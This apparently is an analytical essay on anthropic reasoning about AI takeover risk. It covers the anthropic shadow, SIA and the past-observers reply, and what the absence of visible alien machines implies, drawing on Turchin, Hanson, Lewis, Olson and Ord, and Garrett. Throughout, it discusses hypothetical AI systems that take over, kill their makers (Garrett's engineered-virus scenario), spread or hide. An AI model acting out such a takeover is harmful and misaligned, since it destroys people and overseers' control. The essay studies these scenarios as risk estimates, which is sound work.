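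Turchin raises another objection to SIA, which depends on the number of planets. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe and only 10 are certain to avoid it, about 100 of the dangerous planets survive, so most surviving observers live on a planet that was lucky. He also suggests that some dangers may be common to every habitable planet, in which case there would be no safer kind of planet for SIA to favour.

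These points are about how probable a high risk was to begin with. If planets with an h of 0.9 were a hundred times as common as those with an h of 0.1, a person would start out 99% confident of living on a high-risk one. After finding a clean record, that person should be 92% confident. Survival still reduces the odds of high risk by a factor of nine, as it did when the two hypotheses started out equally likely.

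### The people who came before

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether past people count. The figure of 13 comes from *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth* by PRB, a population research organization, which estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born and that 7.96 billion were alive in mid-2022. That makes 13.7 dead people for each living one, rounded down to 13 here. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* treats the 117 billion as an approximation whose order of magnitude may be plausible. The uncertainty makes little difference, because halving or doubling the total would still give an answer between 0.10 and 0.11 when nobody remains.

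The case for including these people, known as the past-observers or early-observers reply, is that if a danger were severe, most observers would live near its beginning. Turchin illustrates Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' version with a population that has existed for 20,000 years. If extinction had an even chance of happening in each 1,000-year period, only about one history in a million would last that long. If the population stayed the same size until extinction, half of all observers would live in the first thousand years. Finding oneself 20,000 years in would then be strong evidence that the danger was smaller.

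Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also argue against the claim that observers could not have appeared earlier. Anyone who holds this view and explains a long survival record by luck must accept that humanity survived against odds of hundreds of millions to one. It seems overconfident to allow for that much luck in avoiding extinction but rule out any luck in developing language or science early.

Turchin answers by restricting the class to recent, "qualified" observers. He argues that a person should reason as a random member of the group functionally indistinguishable from them, meaning everyone thinking about the same topic. He names Laplace, who calculated the probability that the sun would rise tomorrow, as an early example of someone with the necessary training.

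This answer makes *a* small, but *a* has to be very small for the answer to work. The table shows belief in the high risk for different numbers of past observers, again assuming many Earths and a shared hazard.

| Past observers for each present one | Nobody remains | 100 AIs for each human killed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
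| 13 | 0.11 | 0.025 |

Including one past observer for every ten present ones removes more than a third of the difference between 0.50 and 0.10. Carter was discussing anthropic reasoning in the 1970s, and some of the people who took it up then have died, so a is above zero even for Turchin's class. The value of a is much larger if the class counts observer-moments, because a philosopher who has worked on the subject for thirty years spent nearly all of that time before any AI system could have taken over.

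The date of the danger also matters. The formula leaves out the victims of a catastrophe, which makes sense if they would have died before anyone in the class was born. But an AI catastrophe in the past two or three years would have killed many people who had already thought about the anthropic shadow. If the class counts whole lives, those people belong to it whether or not they survived. The number of humans in the class is then the same on both hypotheses, and if a catastrophe would leave no observers, belief in the high risk is exactly 0.10. The answer stays at 0.50 only if the class is limited to what observers are experiencing at present.

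Even a class limited to observers who live after the danger began is too wide. Suppose dangerous AI systems have existed for two years and the risk was the same in each year. Of 1,000 high-risk planets, about 316 still have people after one year and 100 after two. Of 1,000 low-risk planets, 949 still have people after one year and 900 after two. Across the populations at those two dates, 24% of observers live at the later date if the risk is high and 49% if it is low. Someone at the later date should therefore give the high risk a probability of 0.33.

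Trammell described a rule that would produce a full shadow even with one Earth. The rule first picks a time, then picks among the worlds where somebody is alive at that time, keeping the original odds of each hypothesis. He doubted that anybody endorses it. Finnveden thought a reference class that moves with the date, and includes only people at the same stage of a young civilization, would probably have the same effect. He found this class strange to assume, and noted that Ćirković and colleagues never argue for it. Taylor added that people who use a class that begins after some past danger will treat similar events inconsistently, ignoring their survival of the first cold war but counting survival of the next one as evidence of safety.

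Turchin's reference class excludes medieval peasants because they could not understand the anthropic shadow. Advanced AI systems can understand it, so the class would include machines that outlived us. If one such machine replaced each dead human, belief in the high risk would be 0.10, and if a hundred did, it would be 0.013. His reason for the definition suggests a narrower class, since a machine that remembers a takeover is easy to distinguish from a human who has seen none. But a class limited to observers with the same evidence gives a belief of 0.50 on many Earths, even for a catastrophe that everybody survives.

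Turchin uses the same definition to treat nuclear war almost as an extinction, since few survivors would still be thinking about selection effects. In the example, s would be close to 0 even if most of humanity survived.

Turchin accepts the past-observers reply in some cases. He notes that if the Large Hadron Collider were likely to destroy the vacuum, most scientists should find themselves living before it started or just afterwards, but it had already run for about ten years. He applies the same reasoning to nuclear war, comparing typical waiting times of 10, 100 and 1,000 years. He says that living 75 years after the first nuclear weapons supports the 100-year hypothesis.

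We can check this by treating each figure as an average waiting time T, with a constant risk and a constant population. The likelihood of living at year 75 is then proportional to e^(−75/T) / T. This favours 100 years over 10 by about 85 to 1, and over 1,000 by about 5 to 1. Survival alone favours 1,000 years over 100 by about 2 to 1. Dividing by T reverses that result, because it penalizes a long future in the same way as the doomsday argument.

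The same thing happens in the AI example if the class includes people who have not been born yet. Suppose each safe world will have 1,000 future people for each person alive now, and a catastrophe leaves nobody. Even with 13 past people for each living one, belief in the high risk rises from 0.11 to 0.47, because a low risk now implies many future people whom the reasoner might have been but is not. If a takeover would be followed by equally many future AIs, belief in the high risk falls back to 0.10.

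## What the absence of alien machines shows

The other planets in these calculations were hypothetical, but if civilizations really have arisen elsewhere, people on Earth might be able to see what happened to them. An AI takeover on a distant planet could have happened without affecting whether humans exist, so we could observe it much as Jill, on Mars, could observe a disaster on Earth. Astronomers have found no alien machines, and several writers have drawn conclusions from this about the danger of AI.

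### Why a takeover should be visible

The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, yet no civilization has visibly spread through it. Robin Hanson attributes this to the Great Filter, all the obstacles between lifeless matter and a civilization that expands through space. The main obstacle may be one that humans are already past, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. If it is still ahead of us, most civilizations like ours fail before they spread, and ours probably will too.

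Hanson remarked in passing that a late filter "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible", though AI seems a natural candidate since any technological civilization might build it. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) developed the remark into an argument, which Katja Grace had also made in 2010. An AI that killed its makers and went on to use the resources of other stars would itself be expanding through space. If civilizations usually ended this way, we should see the machines, or they should already have reached Earth and destroyed us.

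Suppose that N other civilizations reached our stage, near enough and long enough ago for us to see what followed, and that each had a chance *a* of producing machines that spread visibly. The probability that we see no such machines is (1 − a)^N. If N is 1,000, seeing none makes any value of *a* above about 0.3% hard to believe, but if N is 0, we would see none even if *a* were 100%.

The observation therefore constrains N and *a* together but provides little evidence about either alone. Lewis concludes that people who think the filter lies ahead should doubt that spreading AI is the main danger. Anyone who does think it is the main danger should conclude that few civilizations get as far as ours.

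### If the filter lies ahead

Grace argued that an empty sky also makes an AI explosion on Earth less likely. If machines from Earth are going to fill the reachable universe, ours is the first civilization to come this close in roughly our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The whole filter must then be behind us. But the empty sky implies that the total filter is large, which is some evidence for a large filter ahead of us as well as behind us.

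SIA makes this conclusion much stronger, because far more civilizations reach our stage if the filter lies ahead than if it lies behind. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu divides the filter into the probability that a star produces a civilization at our level and the probability that such a civilization then expands.

Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization like ours and the chance that such a civilization expands multiply to one in ten billion, and that the first chance is equally likely to be any of the eleven powers of ten from 10^-10 to 1. If it is 10^-10, every civilization like ours expands, and SIA lowers the probability of this case from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 11 billion. If it is 1, every star produces a civilization and almost none expands, and SIA raises the probability of this case from 1 in 11 to 90%. This last case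 can't be true, since we would have noticed neighbours at every star, but the example shows how strongly SIA favours a filter that lies in our future.

So under SIA, people should expect their civilization not to expand. Both peaceful settlement of the galaxy and a takeover by machines that spread become unlikely. Other disasters become more likely, including an AI catastrophe that leaves no working machines.

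Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom on selection effects in the evolution of intelligence, gave an example that separates the effect of seeing no alien machines from the effect of SIA. It starts with four possibilities.

| Possibility | At first | After seeing an empty sky | After adding SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Intelligence is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
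| Intelligence is common but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is rare | 70% | 87.5% | About 0% |

The empty sky rules out the first possibility, and dividing the other three probabilities by the remaining 80% gives the third column. Self-destruction gains only 1.25 percentage points, because rare intelligence explains an empty sky just as well and was already more probable. SIA then weights each probability by the number of civilizations like ours. If "rare" means one civilization where the other possibilities have a million, the probability of rare intelligence falls to about 0.0007%. Nearly all of the increase in the probability of self-destruction in the last column therefore comes from SIA.

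Shulman added that these figures assume we are not in a simulation, which is hard to maintain under SIA. Xu, whose post is based on interviews with Shulman, gives an example in which an expanding civilization creates a trillion times as many simulated people in our apparent position as there would be in a galaxy full of civilizations that never expand. SIA then favours expansion by a trillion to one. It no longer gives a strong reason to expect a late filter for civilizations outside simulations, so someone who accepts SIA can't use Grace's argument without explaining why such simulations would not exist.

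### Machines that arrive soon after their light

Lewis's argument assumes that we would see the machines before they reached us. In the comments on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an earlier version of Lewis's post, one reader objected that machines travelling at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from their expansion. People can observe the sky only from planets that the machines have not reached, and from most of those planets it would still look empty. Another reader compared the argument to ruling out asteroids as a filter because nobody has seen one wipe out humanity.

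The anthropic shadow argument applies here to machines from elsewhere rather than machines built on Earth. If alien machines had reached Earth long ago and used it for raw materials, humans would never have evolved. Humans therefore could not have observed such an arrival, although the machines could have examined the planet they had taken.

The strength of the effect depends on how fast the machines travel. If they travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, they could have reached Earth from a region with v³ times the volume of the region from which light could have. So a fraction v³ of the expansions whose light has had time to reach us would already be here.

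| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Warning time from 100,000 light-years away | Share that would already be here |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 73% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 97% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 99.7% |

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that we become unlikely to see an alien expansion once it exceeds about three quarters of the speed of light, because the machines we could have seen would probably be here instead of us.

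Whether this makes the empty sky uninformative depends on the same choice that divides the two sides elsewhere. Let x be the average number of expansions whose light should have reached us by now. The chance that none has arrived is e^(−xv³), and the chance that we see none on the way is e^(−x(1 − v³)). Suppose v is 0.99 and x is equally likely to be 5, a crowded universe, or 0.1, an almost empty one.

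Someone who takes our existence as given uses only the second probability. Their belief in the crowded universe falls from 50% to 46%, so the empty sky is very weak evidence against it. Someone who counts our existence as evidence multiplies the two probabilities. The result, e^(−x), does not depend on the speed, and their belief in the crowded universe falls to 0.7%. As in Thomas's volcano example, what we could not have observed makes no difference once we also count our existence as evidence.

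If the universe is crowded because fifty times as many civilizations reach our stage, belief in the crowded universe falls only to 27% under SIA, since more civilizations are then in our position. If the same number reach our stage but each is fifty times as likely to expand, belief falls to 0.7% under SIA too.

### Whether humans are early or late

Someone else discussing Lewis's post answered the speed objection by applying the past-observers argument to the cosmos. If intelligence were common and spread at nearly the speed of light, it would have filled most of the available space long ago. Nearly all civilizations with empty skies would then have lived much earlier than we do. The objector found this worrying but wondered whether humans really are late.

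Hanson and colleagues argue that humanity has appeared early compared with most advanced life. They assume that evolution must pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps in a time T is proportional to T^n. With their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. More than 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there are very few hard steps and most planets of long-lived stars are uninhabitable.

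Their explanation is that expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", will fill the universe and prevent new ones from evolving in the regions they control, so civilizations that arise independently must do so early. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We do not see them because they expand very fast. The timing reply therefore does not count against this model, in which the universe is only about half full and our date is typical of civilizations that arise before it fills.

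Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, objects that the model solves one puzzle about typicality but creates another. Hanson and colleagues treat our date as typical of civilizations that arise independently. If SSA is applied to all observers instead, we should expect to live inside a grabby civilization, because most observers would, and we do not. Barta compares this to Pereira's argument against superintelligence. The puzzle would be resolved if automated probes did the expanding and nobody lived in the regions they occupied, or if the expanders were not conscious. Machines that had replaced their makers could fit either description and would still set the deadline, but Barta finds both solutions unappealing.

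Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, reached a simpler result with SIA. SIA favours a universe where civilizations arise often, but not so often that they would already have overrun our galaxy. Balancing these two effects, he found that the probability of at least one expanding civilization being visible from Earth is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the probability is 87.5%. His earlier estimates using SSA were mostly less optimistic, and they depended on how habitable planets will be in the far future. Olson thought SIA was the weakest part of his argument because it produces such a definite answer from so little evidence.

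Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, applied the same model to our own prospects. They let q be the chance that a civilization like ours eventually expands, and found that SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, because a lower q leaves more empty space in which civilizations like ours can arise. Under SIA, someone who initially thought q equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01 should become 98% confident that it is 0.01.

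SIA also divides the prior probability of each expansion speed v by v³. If one expert persuades you that the practical limit is 0.1 of light speed and another, equally convincing, that it is 0.9, you should be 99.9% confident in the lower figure. A perfect survey that found no expanding civilizations would cancel this shift, because slow expanders should have been easy to see. The survey would not change the estimate of q. Only a civilization that began to expand would have evidence that reversed the pessimism about its own future.

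Olson and Ord warn that the shift increases every independent risk that could stop expansion, including extinction. But in their model, a takeover by machines that spread counts as expansion, so the shift towards a low q makes such a takeover less likely, as well as a future in which people keep control and spread. It gives no reason to think one of these more likely than the other. Xu's point about simulations applies here too.

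### Machines that perish, stay at home or hide

People discussing Lewis's post looked for anyone who had seriously argued that AI was the Great Filter, and found only brief mentions in lists of possible explanations. The astronomer Garrett (2024) later made the case at length in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposing that AI destroys most civilizations before they can settle other planets, so that they communicate for only 100 to 200 years.

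Garrett uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. With optimistic values, one arises about every hundred years. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two at any time, and our radio telescopes would probably miss them.

Garrett's filter explains radio silence better than it explains the absence of machines. A civilization stops transmitting when it dies, but machines it had already sent out could keep spreading from star to star indefinitely. At Garrett's rate, ten million civilizations would have arisen in the Milky Way in the past billion years. If one in a million had left such machines, ten expansions would have begun in our galaxy alone. His filter must therefore stop not only the civilizations but also, almost without exception, their machines.

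Garrett describes two routes to destruction, and only the first destroys the AI too. In that one, rival groups give AI control of their weapons and start a war that destroys everything, "including the AI systems themselves", as he writes in The Conversation. In the second, a superintelligent AI eliminates its makers, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett acknowledges that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to exploring space, so the second route is open to the objection from Hanson, Grace and Lewis.

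*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes another way the machines could stop working. Falling populations eventually end each civilization, and its machines, which never became more than tools, fail after their owners are gone. Dougan infers that machines will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the galaxy. But a probe that copies itself could spread without being conscious, so the absence of visible alien machines does not support that inference without further assumptions.

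The machines might also survive but never leave their own planetary system. An AI system told to keep everyone on its planet happy for as long as their sun lasts might have no use for other stars. A reader of Lewis's post replied that such a system could send out probes, using few of its resources, to make sure nothing interfered with its work.

Alien machines might also spread and hide. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that species that make themselves conspicuous may attract attackers, so that the survivors are mostly discreet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilization with AI and self-sufficient industry would have good reasons, such as preserving knowledge, to send out at least quiet probes or archives. The fact that we see no alien machines is therefore evidence against conspicuous engineering, but much weaker evidence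 against small machines.

One commenter on Lewis's post modelled hiding as a game. A hundred players sit in separate rooms, and one of them is the strongest without knowing it. If the strongest player expands, they win a large prize and everyone else gets nothing. If the strongest player hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing. Cautious players might all hide. Others replied that a civilization using the energy of many stars would give off heat that is hard to conceal, so it could not easily expand on a large scale and stay hidden.

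Each of these explanations has to hold for nearly every civilization. Hanson and colleagues calculated that if quiet civilizations last a million years on average, the chance of one becoming grabby must be below about 1 in 10,000 for even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, and below about 1 in 10 million for one to exist there now. Garrett's civilizations last a much shorter time, so the chance would have to be even lower for one or two of them to exist now.

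### What this implies for a takeover on Earth

These arguments concern how often civilizations produce something that spreads, which is different from how often they lose control of AI. Suppose 90% of civilizations with advanced AI lose control of it, 10% keep control, and the machines spread in both cases. Reversing the percentages would not change how many expansions we should see. The absence of alien machines would then be no evidence about whether people will keep control.

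The absence of alien machines is evidence about AI takeover if takeover makes a civilization more or less visible. It would count against takeover if machines that took over usually spread and civilizations that kept control usually stayed at home, and in favour of takeover if the reverse were true. Nobody has observed either kind of civilization, so which way the evidence points depends on guesses about what each would want.

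The strength of this evidence depends on how many civilizations have reached our stage. Xu cites work by Sandberg and colleagues in which the uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. Lewis allows that a planet might have only a one in a googol (10^100) chance of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has a one in ten chance of getting through an intelligence explosion safely. We would then expect to see no alien machines, even though the risk of a takeover on Earth would be 90%.

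Some AI takeovers would be invisible from Earth even if they were common. If AI systems governed a planet whose people were alive but powerless, and built nothing beyond it, astronomers would have little evidence to find. Light also takes time to arrive, so a takeover 1,000 light-years away in the year 1500 could not be seen from Earth until 2500. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction of expanding civilizations astronomers should already have detected in existing data.

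Olson and Ord note that the shape of an expanding region would reveal how fast it was growing. But astronomers who saw one might still not know whether the beings who started the expansion were alive, or whether they had chosen it.
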